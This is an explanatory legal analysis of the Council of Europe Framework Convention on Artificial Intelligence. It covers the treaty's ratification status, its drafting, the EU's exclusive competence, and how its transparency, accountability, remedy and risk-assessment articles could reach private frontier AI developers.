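# The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and its reach over private frontier developers

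## What the Convention is and where ratification stands

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies develop or use AI systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Earlier international texts on AI, such as the OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, are non-binding recommendations. The Convention is the first AI treaty meant to bind the states that join it, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and on 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union (EU).

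Article 1 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) states the aim that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems should be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The Explanatory Report, the official commentary issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), gives eight examples of such activities, from planning and design through data collection, model building and testing to operation and retirement. Following the OECD's definition of November 2023, Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce results such as forecasts, text, advice or decisions. This definition covers both chatbots and programs that score loan applications. The treaty has no separate category for the most capable models, and no threshold of computing power above which extra duties begin.

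### The Council of Europe and the European Union

Ten European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949. It is based in Strasbourg, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. Its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, consists of the foreign ministers of the 46 member states.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. Its 46 members are the 27 EU states and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Türkiye. The EU can pass laws such as the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which applies directly to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. The Council of Europe has no power to legislate, so it drafts treaties, and each government decides whether to accept them.

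### States, companies and frontier developers

A treaty creates duties for those that consent to it, and only states and certain international organisations can consent to the Convention, so a company can neither sign nor breach it. Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Act directly regulates public and private providers and users of AI systems, while the Convention regulates the conduct of states and affects private companies only indirectly.

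If a company's chatbot leaks its users' medical details, the Convention gives those users no claim against the company. It requires each state that has joined to have measures in place to protect privacy, and a state without them is at fault and answers to the other states in the treaty. Any obligations on the company have to come from national law or, in the EU, from EU law. Each state also chooses, in a declaration, how it will deal with private companies, so the treaty can affect the same company differently in different countries.

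Frontier developers are the small number of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all based in California. Google DeepMind runs its research from London but belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. China has the second large group, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral AI, in Paris, is the best-known developer in the EU. The states with the most direct power over frontier developers are therefore the United States, which has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and China, which took no part in drafting it and cannot at present sign.

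### What makes it a framework convention

The Council of Europe has written few framework conventions, one of which is its 1995 treaty on the protection of national minorities. According to Stoyanova, an ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and gives each state wide discretion in carrying them out. The committee that first studied an AI treaty saw three reasons to prefer the looser form: detailed duties might be premature for a technology still changing fast, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

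Article 12 requires each Party (a state, or the EU, for which the Convention is in force) to take measures, "as appropriate", to "promote" the reliability of AI systems, but it sets no standard of reliability and names no test that a system must pass. Many other articles require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the drafters chose those verbs so that existing laws could count. Administrative practice, guidance and measures without legal force can count too. The Convention applies each Party's existing human rights obligations to AI and, according to the report, is not intended to create new human rights or new human rights obligations.

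How much this weakens the treaty is disputed. Stoyanova argues that more abstract obligations are not necessarily less robust, which is partly right, because a general duty can cover harms that no one thought to list in 2024. But a general duty with this much latitude is hard to enforce, because a government accused of neglecting it can nearly always cite some existing law in its defence.

The preamble leaves room for more precise instruments later. International climate law developed this way, with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement following a 1992 UN framework convention that contained few hard commitments. The AI Convention can also be amended, but this is slow because an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. The drafters intended amendments mainly for minor procedural changes and expected major changes to be made by protocol. A protocol on frontier models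 is conceivable, though it would bind only the states that ratified it.

### How governments drafted it

Work on the Convention began in May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, meeting in Helsinki, called for a feasibility study of a legal framework for AI. According to the resulting study, the ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) on 11 September 2019 to carry it out. CAHAI published the study in December 2020, with a framework convention among the options. A year later it adopted a final paper on the possible elements of a treaty, and its mandate ended.

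Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text from 2022 to 2024. The Committee of Ministers opened the talks to non-member states, and eleven took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The Council of Europe's overview of the treaty also includes academics in this group.

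CAI left the contentious points to confidential meetings of a drafting group, and the public records of its ten plenary sessions do not show what position any state took. It released four drafts, in June 2022 and in February, July and December 2023. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the preparatory papers in April 2025, it replied that they were not open to the public. She reports a complaint from civil society groups that American involvement weakened the safeguards and kept the groups out of the drafting sessions. The first part of that complaint is hard to check because, as she notes, outsiders cannot document what any one government achieved. The drafts do show that the earliest versions gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review, and applied directly to private companies, and that the July 2023 draft dropped both.

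This secrecy is normal for the Council of Europe, and it is why the Explanatory Report is important. In 1965 the Committee of Ministers refused to publish the preparatory papers of the Council's treaties. It agreed instead to allow commentaries that would help readers apply a treaty without revealing who had argued for what. The Explanatory Report to the AI Convention opens with a warning that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova still treats it as an important aid to interpretation because the negotiators settled it together with the treaty text.

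CAI finished its draft in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 at the Council of Europe's annual ministerial meeting in Strasbourg. The signing ceremony took place on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The first to sign included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*.

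### The eight chapters

The Convention is short: 36 articles, most of them a sentence or two long.

| Chapter | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–3 | Aim, definition of an AI system, scope and exclusions |
| II. General obligations | 4–5 | Protection of human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law |
| III. Principles | 6–13 | Dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, safe innovation |
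| IV. Remedies | 14–15 | Complaints, information for affected people, procedural safeguards |
| V. Risks and adverse impacts | 16 | Identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks |
| VI. Implementation | 17–22 | Non-discrimination, children and people with disabilities, public consultation, digital skills, existing rights |
| VII. Follow-up and co-operation | 23–26 | Conference of the Parties, reports, exchange of information, national oversight bodies |
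| VIII. Final clauses | 27–36 | Relation to other treaties, amendment, disputes, signature, entry into force, withdrawal |

Chapters II to VI contain the Convention's substantive provisions. For private companies, a state may either apply these chapters in full or take "other appropriate measures" instead.

### From signature to entry into force

A state joins the Convention in two steps. Its government first signs the text to endorse it and signal that it intends to join. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying. In most countries parliament approves the treaty before ratification, which takes effect when the government deposits a formal document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Article 30 also allows "acceptance" or "approval", which are other names for ratification. The treaty is not in force for any state, even one that has ratified, until enough signatories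 have done so.

Article 30 requires five ratifications for the Convention to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The minimum of three follows the organisation's usual practice, according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. Once both conditions are met, the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

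The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed the following position on 23 October 2026.

| Signatories | Date of signature | Counts towards the five? | Counts towards the three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15 Council of Europe states outside the EU:** Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | Yes, on ratifying | Yes, on ratifying |
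| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 | same | same |
| Liechtenstein | 27 February 2025 | same | same |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | same | same |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | same | same |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 | same | same |
| Armenia | 27 January 2026 | same | same |
| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 | same | same |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 | same | same |
| **5 states outside the Council of Europe:** Israel, United States | 5 September 2024 | Yes, on ratifying | No |
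| Canada, Japan | 11 February 2025 | same | No |
| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 | same | No |
| **European Union** | 5 September 2024 | Yes: ratified 15 May 2026 | No |

The EU deposited its ratification during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, Albania became the 21st signatory (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states. Ratification by Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay would bring the total to five without meeting the member-state requirement, whereas ratification by Andorra, Moldova, San Marino and any one other signatory would meet both requirements. The size of a country's AI industry is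 irrelevant to the count, so the Convention could enter into force without the United States or the United Kingdom. Its entry into force would therefore, by itself, be little evidence of its reach over frontier developers.

If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, and three of the five came from member states, the three-month waiting period would end on 15 April and the Convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027. Counting from that date, the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of the Parties' representatives, would have until 1 May 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure, and the first five Parties would owe their first reports by 1 May 2029. A state that ratifies later has its own waiting period, so if Japan ratified on 10 June 2027, the Convention would bind it from 1 October 2027.

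There is no sign of a ratification since October 2026. The few recent signings listed on the Council of Europe Treaty Office's home page on 2 December 2026 were all of treaties on sport or television, but that list is a selection and so is weak evidence. The Dutch Treaty Database can run about a month behind events. Its change log shows that it recorded Bosnia and Herzegovina's signature of 9 December 2025 on 9 January 2026. But even if four ratifications from late September 2026 were missing from the register, the waiting period means the Convention could not enter into force before 1 January 2027. The Council of Europe's overview page already lists the EU under "Parties", but in the stricter usage of treaty law, a Party is one for which the treaty is in force, and the Convention had none at the start of December 2026.

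A Party may also withdraw at any time under Article 35 by notifying the Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect after a waiting period of the same length.

### Why no EU state has signed

France, Germany and the other 25 EU states are not on the list, although Article 30 opens the Convention to every member of the Council of Europe and Article 27 contains a rule for Parties that are also EU members. They are absent because the EU claims exclusive competence over the Convention, meaning that only the EU may conclude it. The legal basis for such a claim is Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. The AI Act contains common rules on much the same subject, and 27 separate sets of commitments could interfere with them.

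Agreements that the EU concludes bind its 27 member states under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so those states are not exempt from the Convention even though none of them has signed it. Some counts of the signatories exceed thirty because they include these 27 states, but none of them can supply one of the three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states.

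The EU's exclusive competence has limits. National security, for example, remains the responsibility of each EU state. In its declaration on territory, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU applies the Convention to its territories only "with regard to the competence of the Union". This leaves some doubt about who, if anyone, has accepted the Convention's duties for public bodies that act outside the scope of EU law. The doubt matters less for frontier developers, since the sale of AI systems in Europe clearly falls under the AI Act. In a Council decision of August 2024 that Stoyanova quotes, the EU chose to apply the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. That choice concerns how the treaty is carried out and does not settle who may sign it.

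The claim means that 27 of the 46 member states cannot supply the ratifications needed for entry into force, which leaves 19. Fifteen of those have signed, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. At least three of the 19 must ratify, and after more than two years none had.

### What a signature obliges a state to do

A signature without ratification has some legal effect. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

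Article 18 imposes a narrow duty. A state would clearly breach it by signing a treaty to return looted paintings and then burning them, because ratification could no longer achieve anything. But the article does not require a signatory to start carrying out the treaty, so the United Kingdom and Japan need not set up an oversight body, require risk assessments or report to anyone merely because they have signed.

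It is hard to think of an act by a signatory that would defeat the AI Convention's purpose and so breach Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 1 of the AI Convention states that purpose very generally, and a government that leaves its AI companies unregulated for a few years can still protect human rights later. A law that barred every public authority from acting on human rights harms caused by AI might come closer, but it would probably already breach the signatory's existing human rights obligations, which would give critics a better argument than Article 18.

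The rule is also weaker for the two signatories that matter most for frontier developers, the United States and the EU. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so the duty binds it only so far as it forms part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. American governments have accepted much of the Vienna Convention as customary law. The United States can also end the duty with a letter, as it did in May 2002 when it informed the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party to the statute of the International Criminal Court. For the EU, the duty also rests on custom, because the 1969 Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, and a parallel 1986 convention that extends the same rule to international organisations has never entered into force.

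### How other states can join

The eleven non-member states of the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations may sign the Convention at any time. All but six (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) have signed.

Any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation to join. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can issue one only after the Convention enters into force. It must first consult the Parties and obtain their unanimous consent. The decision to invite requires a two-thirds majority in the Committee and the vote of every Party with a seat there. An invited state joins by accession, a single step with the same effect as signature and ratification together.

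Each Party can therefore veto newcomers. Consent may be a formality for India, South Korea or Brazil. China matters most for frontier developers, and its accession would need the consent of the EU and every state that had ratified by then, including the United States if it had done so. Many non-European states have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which has more than seventy Parties, but China has not.

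## Duties of transparency and oversight

Article 8 is the Convention's main provision on what companies and public bodies must disclose about AI systems and on who oversees those systems. It requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures" so that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" exist for activities within the lifecycle of AI systems. These requirements must be "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" and cover the identification of AI-generated content. Article 9 adds a duty on accountability, and Articles 14 and 15 detail the information, complaint routes and safeguards that people should have when an AI system affects their rights.

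### The wording of Article 8

As with the Convention's other "adopt or maintain" duties, a state can satisfy Article 8 through existing laws, court decisions or industry agreements on self-regulation. But according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, it should first assess the risks and then decide whether existing law is enough. Under the commentary on Article 4, frameworks should be "sufficient and effective" as AI develops. A state with a good data protection law but no measure on AI-generated content would therefore have to adopt one.

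The verb "ensure" in Article 8 is stronger than "promote" in Article 12 or "seek to ensure" in Article 5. But a state must ensure only that requirements are in place. It does not breach Article 8 merely because a company breaks a well-designed disclosure rule.

The word "requirements" in Article 8 is awkward for states that prefer voluntary commitments. The Explanatory Report counts recommendations and ethical guidelines as forms of oversight, but a company is free to ignore a recommendation, so it is hard to call one a requirement. The French text uses *exigences*, which is no softer. Since the Explanatory Report is not authoritative, one can fairly argue that a state relying entirely on voluntary codes would fall short of Article 8, though no one can test that argument until the Convention is in force.

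The word "adequate" in Article 8 probably adds little. The French text, which is as authentic as the English, has no separate word for it and refers only to requirements *adaptées*, or suited, to the contexts and risks. It would therefore be hard to read "adequate" as an independent minimum standard.

The phrase about contexts and risks applies a general rule from Article 1(2) that a state's measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. A state might therefore barely regulate a language model that writes video game dialogue but set strict rules for the same model when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first. These measures can include general laws on discrimination or data protection, because Article 1(2) accepts measures that apply whatever the technology. Each Party decides how to balance the competing interests, and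 the drafters allow it to consider its "national agenda for artificial intelligence" as long as it protects human rights. A government that hopes to attract AI developers may therefore give that aim some weight.

Tailoring requirements to context works best for a system with one purpose. The drafters name healthcare, finance, immigration, border services and criminal justice as fields where people particularly need to understand a decision, and Stoyanova infers that Article 8 may require more in those fields. A general-purpose model can be used in all five, often without its developer knowing. A state that regulates strictly by context will tend to place most requirements on the hospital or the bank and few on the developer.

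Stoyanova traces the reference to AI-generated content in Article 8 to a late draft, from December 2023, and found no other notable change to the article between drafts. The drafters suggest labels and watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in a system's output), but only where these techniques are available and have proved effective for the type of content. A state could therefore require watermarks in images but exempt text on the ground that no text watermark works well enough. Article 8 also does not specify whether the developer, the platform or the user must apply the label.

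### What the drafters count as transparency

Paragraphs 56 to 65 of the Explanatory Report explain the transparency and oversight duties in Article 8. Transparency means that "appropriate artificial intelligence actors" can understand how a system works and reaches decisions. Other stakeholders should be able to do so "where necessary and appropriate". The first group consists of professionals, such as a bank that builds a product on a developer's model. Disclosure to the public is more conditional.

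The drafters have in mind measures for record-keeping and communication. Records could cover where the training data came from, whether the sources were valid, how the developer trained and tested the system, and what it did to reduce risks. Communication could cover the system's purpose, its known limitations, the assumptions behind its design and details of the underlying model. People affected by a system might also learn how far it automates important decisions about them. Copyright holders could use such disclosures to enforce their rights. Much of this resembles the technical documents that frontier developers already publish with new models. However, the drafters qualify nearly every item with "could", "may" or "as appropriate", so a state can leave any one of them out.

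The convention's drafters distinguish explainability, the capacity to give an understandable reason for a particular output, from interpretability, the ability to understand how a system arrives at its outputs in general. A lender can often explain a decision by listing the factors its scoring program considers, which is the drafters' own example of an explanation. The developer of a large language model usually cannot give such a list with any confidence, because the model computes its answers from billions of learned numerical values. The drafters accept that even a system's designers often cannot trace the precise path to an outcome, and they conclude that transparency is then a matter of degree.

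The 2020 feasibility study, in a passage Stoyanova quotes, recommended that where no explanation is possible, the system should at least be auditable, and that public authorities should be able to audit it when there are sound indications of non-compliance. Article 8 contains no such fallback, which is a serious omission for frontier models because they are among the hardest systems to explain.

### Oversight and its limits

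Oversight covers almost anything that helps to "monitor, evaluate, and guide" work on AI. The Explanatory Report lists laws, codes of practice, audits, certification, technical standards, public consultations, education programmes, and authorities for data protection, equality and consumer protection. The list is so broad that nearly every government can claim to have some oversight already. The item closest to the concerns about frontier models is "continuous monitoring of current developing capabilities", but the report does not specify who should do this or how often.

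Human oversight and protection for whistleblowers are optional. The drafters "encourage" states to make sure people can effectively oversee AI systems throughout their lifecycle. They call protection from retaliation "one option, in some cases" for employees who report misconduct or question the truth of a company's public statements. Protection for questioning public statements could matter at a frontier developer, because outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish about its safety testing. Article 26 separately requires a national mechanism to check compliance with the Convention.

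States may limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, privacy, national security, public order, judicial independence and the rights of third parties. They must strike "a proper balance" between these interests and transparency, so a company's claim of confidentiality should not be enough by itself to justify withholding information. A sensible compromise would give a regulator confidential access to information withheld from the public. But the Convention does not require this, and it would be difficult to prove that a state had given trade secrets too much weight.

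### Who answers for harm

Under Article 9, each Party must have measures that secure "accountability and responsibility" when the development or use of AI damages human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Stoyanova finds it unclear why the article needs both words, since accountability usually refers to broader and vaguer mechanisms than responsibility. A state can comply through civil liability, criminal law, administrative penalties or specific duties for operators. The drafters want clear lines of responsibility so that harmful outcomes can be traced to a particular person or organisation. They also state that private organisations must be subject to these rules.

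Article 9 leaves national law to decide how responsibility is divided between companies. Suppose a bank builds a loan adviser on a frontier developer's model and the adviser treats applicants from one ethnic group worse than others. National law would satisfy the article if it held the bank, the developer or both liable, but not if a legal gap let each blame the other and left no one answerable. The drafters also read the article as requiring measures that make those in charge of AI systems consider risks in advance, which overlaps with the risk assessment duties in Article 16.

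### Information, complaints and safeguards

Articles 14 and 15 leave states less discretion than Article 8 does. They belong to the chapter on remedies, so they fall outside Article 6, which lets each state carry out the principles of Chapter III "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". They also specify results that a state must achieve.

Article 14(1) requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that a state's international obligations already require remedies. Its second paragraph adds three supporting measures:

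- Someone must document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights and about their use. Authorised bodies must receive it and, "where appropriate and applicable", so must the people affected.
- That information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant, to contest the use of the system at all.
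- People must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. In some situations, the drafters add, public interest organisations might complain too.

These measures exist because a person who loses a job opportunity to an algorithm may not know that one was used, and cannot make much of a case without some information about it. Yet Stoyanova points out that Article 14 contains no straightforward duty to inform people that a system was used on them.

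Article 15(1) requires states to ensure that people whose human rights are significantly affected by an AI system have effective procedural guarantees under existing law. The Explanatory Report gives the example of human review of a decision, before or after it takes effect. It adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, respond to its human operator, and have overseers with the necessary competence and authority. This is one of the few passages in which the drafters directly address control over an AI system. It covers systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, so it would not obviously apply to a model that a developer is still testing internally.

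Article 15(2) requires states to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. The drafters think a chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice, but a system that is obviously a machine would not, nor would a police operation that the notice would defeat. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft was stronger. It gave any person a right to know and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human, but the final text contains neither.

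### The "significantly affect" threshold

The Convention covers activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, but the documentation duty in Article 14 applies only to systems that could "significantly affect" those rights. Article 15(1) requires an actual significant impact. A program that recommends songs based on a user's listening history uses personal data, so it has some bearing on privacy and may well fall under Article 8. A state could still reasonably find that the program does not significantly affect human rights, and so not apply the documentation duty to its developer.

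Stoyanova asks who decides whether an effect is significant. Paragraph 101 of the Explanatory Report leaves the judgment to the Parties, who should consider the context and their existing human rights law. They have similar discretion in deciding whether a system "substantially informed" a decision. This discretion has some limits. For example, a government could not credibly call the effects of an AI hiring system insignificant if its own courts treat discrimination in hiring as a serious breach of rights.

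Stoyanova's main objection is that the threshold creates two classes of harm, which human rights law does not generally do. Once a measure interferes with a person's right, that person is entitled to a remedy, and the severity of the interference affects only how robust the procedure must be. This criticism is sound, but the damage is limited because Article 21 preserves every right that people already have under national law or other treaties, and someone with a minor complaint can still use those. That person does lose the Convention's extra help in obtaining information, without which the existing remedies may be of little use.

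### A state applies the articles to a chatbot company

The table below covers a hypothetical Party that has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. A company there offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public and sells other businesses access to the underlying model. In the table, "may" refers to measures that the drafters suggest, and "need not" refers to measures that appear neither in these four articles nor in the commentary on them.

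| The state… | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Must** have | Some transparency and oversight requirements suited to the chatbot's risks | Article 8 |
| | A measure on identifying AI-generated content | Article 8 |
| | Rules under which someone answers for adverse impacts | Article 9 |
| | An effective way for people to complain to an authority | Article 14(2)(c) |
| | An effort to see that users know they are dealing with a machine, if the context calls for it | Article 15(2) |
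| **Must** have, if it judges the effect on human rights significant | Documentation, access for authorised bodies, and enough information for people to contest decisions | Article 14(2)(a)–(b) |
| | Effective procedural safeguards | Article 15(1) |
| **May** require | Disclosure of data provenance, training methods, known limitations and risk mitigation | Paragraphs 57–58 |
| | Watermarks or labels in particular | Paragraph 59 |
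| | Audits, certification or monitoring of capabilities | Paragraph 63 |
| | Protection for whistleblowers | Paragraph 64 |
| **Need not** require | A published safety framework | None |
| | Reports of dangerous capabilities | None |
| | Notices to the government or the public after a serious incident | None |

Article 22 allows a state to give more protection than the Convention requires, so a state could also impose everything in the last group. Article 16 adds separate duties on risk assessment and testing.

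The state's most important choice for the developer is whether to apply the threshold to the model as a whole or to individual uses. Under the first reading, the state may conclude that a chatbot with millions of users, including children and people seeking medical or legal advice, could significantly affect human rights. The developer would then have to document the model and open its records to authorised bodies. Under the second, the duty might fall only on, for example, a letting agency that uses the model to rank prospective tenants. A rejected tenant would be entitled to information from the agency, which might have to ask the developer for some of it. Both readings fit Article 14, which refers to systems "and their relevant usage".

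The notice duty has a similarly uneven effect. It hardly affects the company's own branded chatbot, because users already know it is a machine. It matters more when another business gives the model a human name and puts it on a customer service line.

A state could meet most of these duties without passing a law on frontier AI. Data protection and consumer law might cover much of the disclosure, a labelling code might cover generated content, and an equality body could receive complaints. If a developer discovered in testing that its model could break into computer networks, Articles 8, 9, 14 and 15 would not oblige the state to make the developer disclose the finding. The state could demand it as "relevant information" under Article 14, but this would be an ambitious reading because the article is meant to help people obtain remedies.

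### Whether such open wording binds

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) observed that the draft often contained "very general and abstract provisions", which it attributed to the need to accommodate diverse legal traditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, had representatives in the EU's delegation at the talks. It was more critical, warning in March 2024 that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would inevitably lead states to apply the treaty differently, which would undermine legal certainty and the treaty's added value.

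A more radical criticism is that the articles create no new obligations. The best evidence for this is paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report, which disclaims any new human rights obligations. If the criticism is right, Article 8 only restates duties that states already had.

The sentence critics cite also describes "various legally binding obligations" in Chapters II to VI, which are meant to help states apply existing human rights to AI. A state can take on a new duty to make companies keep records without anyone gaining a new human right. Critics who rely on the commentary also have to accept its paragraph 101, which refers to "specific new obligations" when it explains the threshold for documentation and safeguards.

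Switzerland's experience suggests that the AI Convention requires more than the European Convention on Human Rights and a modern data protection law, both of which already apply there. The *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a legal analysis by the Bundesamt für Justiz, the federal office of justice, concluded that existing Swiss law would cover the Convention only in part. Additions seemed necessary, particularly to make AI systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and secure oversight. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from OFCOM, the Swiss federal communications office, the government is drafting an act with rules on transparency and supervision, among other subjects, and plans to consult on it in spring 2027.

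The Swiss case is good evidence that the Convention requires something new, though it comes from one conscientious country. The lawyers also thought Switzerland needed some changes to deal with AI whether or not it ratified, so the Convention is not the only reason for them. The Swiss government intends to implement part of the treaty through guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. A less careful government could read the same articles and conclude that its existing law is enough.

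Stoyanova defends the abstract wording partly by comparing the Convention with the AI Act, which imposes its main duties on systems in a high-risk class. A program that helps officials examine asylum claims can escape that class if it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The Convention has no such class, which is a real advantage for Articles 8 and 9. It is much less of one for Articles 14 and 15, where, as Stoyanova recognises, the words "significantly" and "substantially" also allow systems to escape the duties.

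Her second reason is that the duties take their content from human rights law. The Convention's stated purpose is full consistency with human rights, and lawyers interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, so "adequate" transparency should mean at least as much as human rights law requires. The Convention could also influence human rights law, because the European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties. The Court might use Article 8 to decide whether a government had done enough to protect someone from a company's AI system. Because the Court's judgments are binding, this would give the article legal force despite its vague wording.

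This argument's weakness is that human rights law is itself still vague about AI, as Stoyanova concedes. Stoyanova, whose article appeared in December 2025, knew of no judgment by the Strasbourg court on harm from an AI system. The nearest cases concerned mass surveillance, data retention and facial recognition. Reading one open-ended duty in the light of another therefore gives officials little help in deciding what a chatbot company must publish.

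The articles are binding, but they require little. A state with no transparency requirements for AI, or no way for people to complain, would be in breach. Once a state has reasonable measures in place, it can largely decide how strict they are, so the EDPS was right to expect wide differences. Court judgments may make the duties stricter in Europe over time. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States are not subject to any international human rights court, so if they ratify, the strength of these duties will depend mostly on their own legislatures and judges.

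## Risk assessment, testing and catastrophic risk

Article 16, the Convention's provision on managing risk, requires states to look for harm before it happens, whereas Articles 8, 9, 14 and 15 mostly help people who already deal with an AI system or have been harmed by one. Article 16 is therefore the most likely basis in the treaty for requiring a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. Whether it requires such testing depends on how much discretion it leaves to each state, and on whether a danger such as help with a biological weapon counts as a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

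### What Article 16 requires

Article 16(1) obliges each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, with regard to their "actual and potential impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The sentence contains no "as appropriate", so a state without any such measures would be in breach. Under Article 16(2), the measures must:

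- take due account of a system's context and intended use
- take due account of the severity and probability of potential impacts
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake and of other stakeholders
- apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle
- include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts
- include documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them
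- require, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use and after significant modifications.

The list does not specify who carries out the assessment. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a Party can classify AI systems by risk in regulation, have companies assess their own systems, or do both. It can limit company assessments to certain categories of system and reduce the paperwork for firms with less capacity. The Convention does not oblige a state to include frontier models in those categories. But a government that did all the assessments itself would struggle to satisfy Article 16(2) for such a model, because only the developer knows in detail how it trained the model and can test it before release. In practice, the state would have to impose duties on the developer or negotiate access.

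The drafters add duration and reversibility to the usual risk factors of severity and probability, and they let Parties weigh a system's expected benefits to society. The treaty has no formula for combining these factors and no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. One government could therefore prioritize a remote chance of mass casualties, another could prioritize frequent but minor discrimination, and both could defend their choice under Article 16.

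The testing duty is the weakest item on the list. "Where appropriate" lets a state exempt whole classes of system, and the article does not specify what the tests must cover, what counts as passing or who must receive the results. The drafters say only that testing "may include" giving independent auditors access to aspects of a system. It is also unclear what counts as a significant modification. A developer that gives a released model further training, or lets it operate a computer, may have changed its risks considerably. The meaning of "first use" is uncertain too, since a developer's staff often use a model before customers do, and the Convention largely excludes systems not yet available for use.

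A state could not, however, comply by requiring tests alone. If its law let a developer release a model unchanged after the required tests revealed a serious danger to people's lives, the state would have met the testing requirement but not the requirement in Article 16(1) for measures to prevent or mitigate the risk.

Article 16(3) deals with harm that has already occurred. Parties must have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are adequately addressed, and records of those impacts should inform later risk management. The drafters mention that this documentation could include public reporting of adverse impacts. A national AI incident reporting scheme would be a natural way to implement the article, although the article does not require one.

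### The moratorium clause

If a Party considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, Article 16(4) requires it to assess whether they call for a moratorium, a ban or another measure. The article does not require a ban, and each Party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether a milder measure would suffice.

The clause is somewhat circular, because the duty to assess whether a ban is needed arises only once the state considers a use incompatible. A state that never examined a use would not trigger the clause, though it might breach the duty in Article 16(1) to identify risks.

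The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report reserves bans and moratoria for unacceptable risks and suggests that governments first examine whether other measures could reduce the risk. It recommends public consultation and regular review, so that governments can lift a ban once the risk has fallen enough or add one when a new unacceptable practice appears.

The clause covers "certain uses" of AI systems, such as identifying faces in a crowd. It does not mention training a class of models, so it would not require a government even to consider a pause in frontier development. A government could still impose such a pause under its own law, as Article 22 allows.

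### Reliability and security

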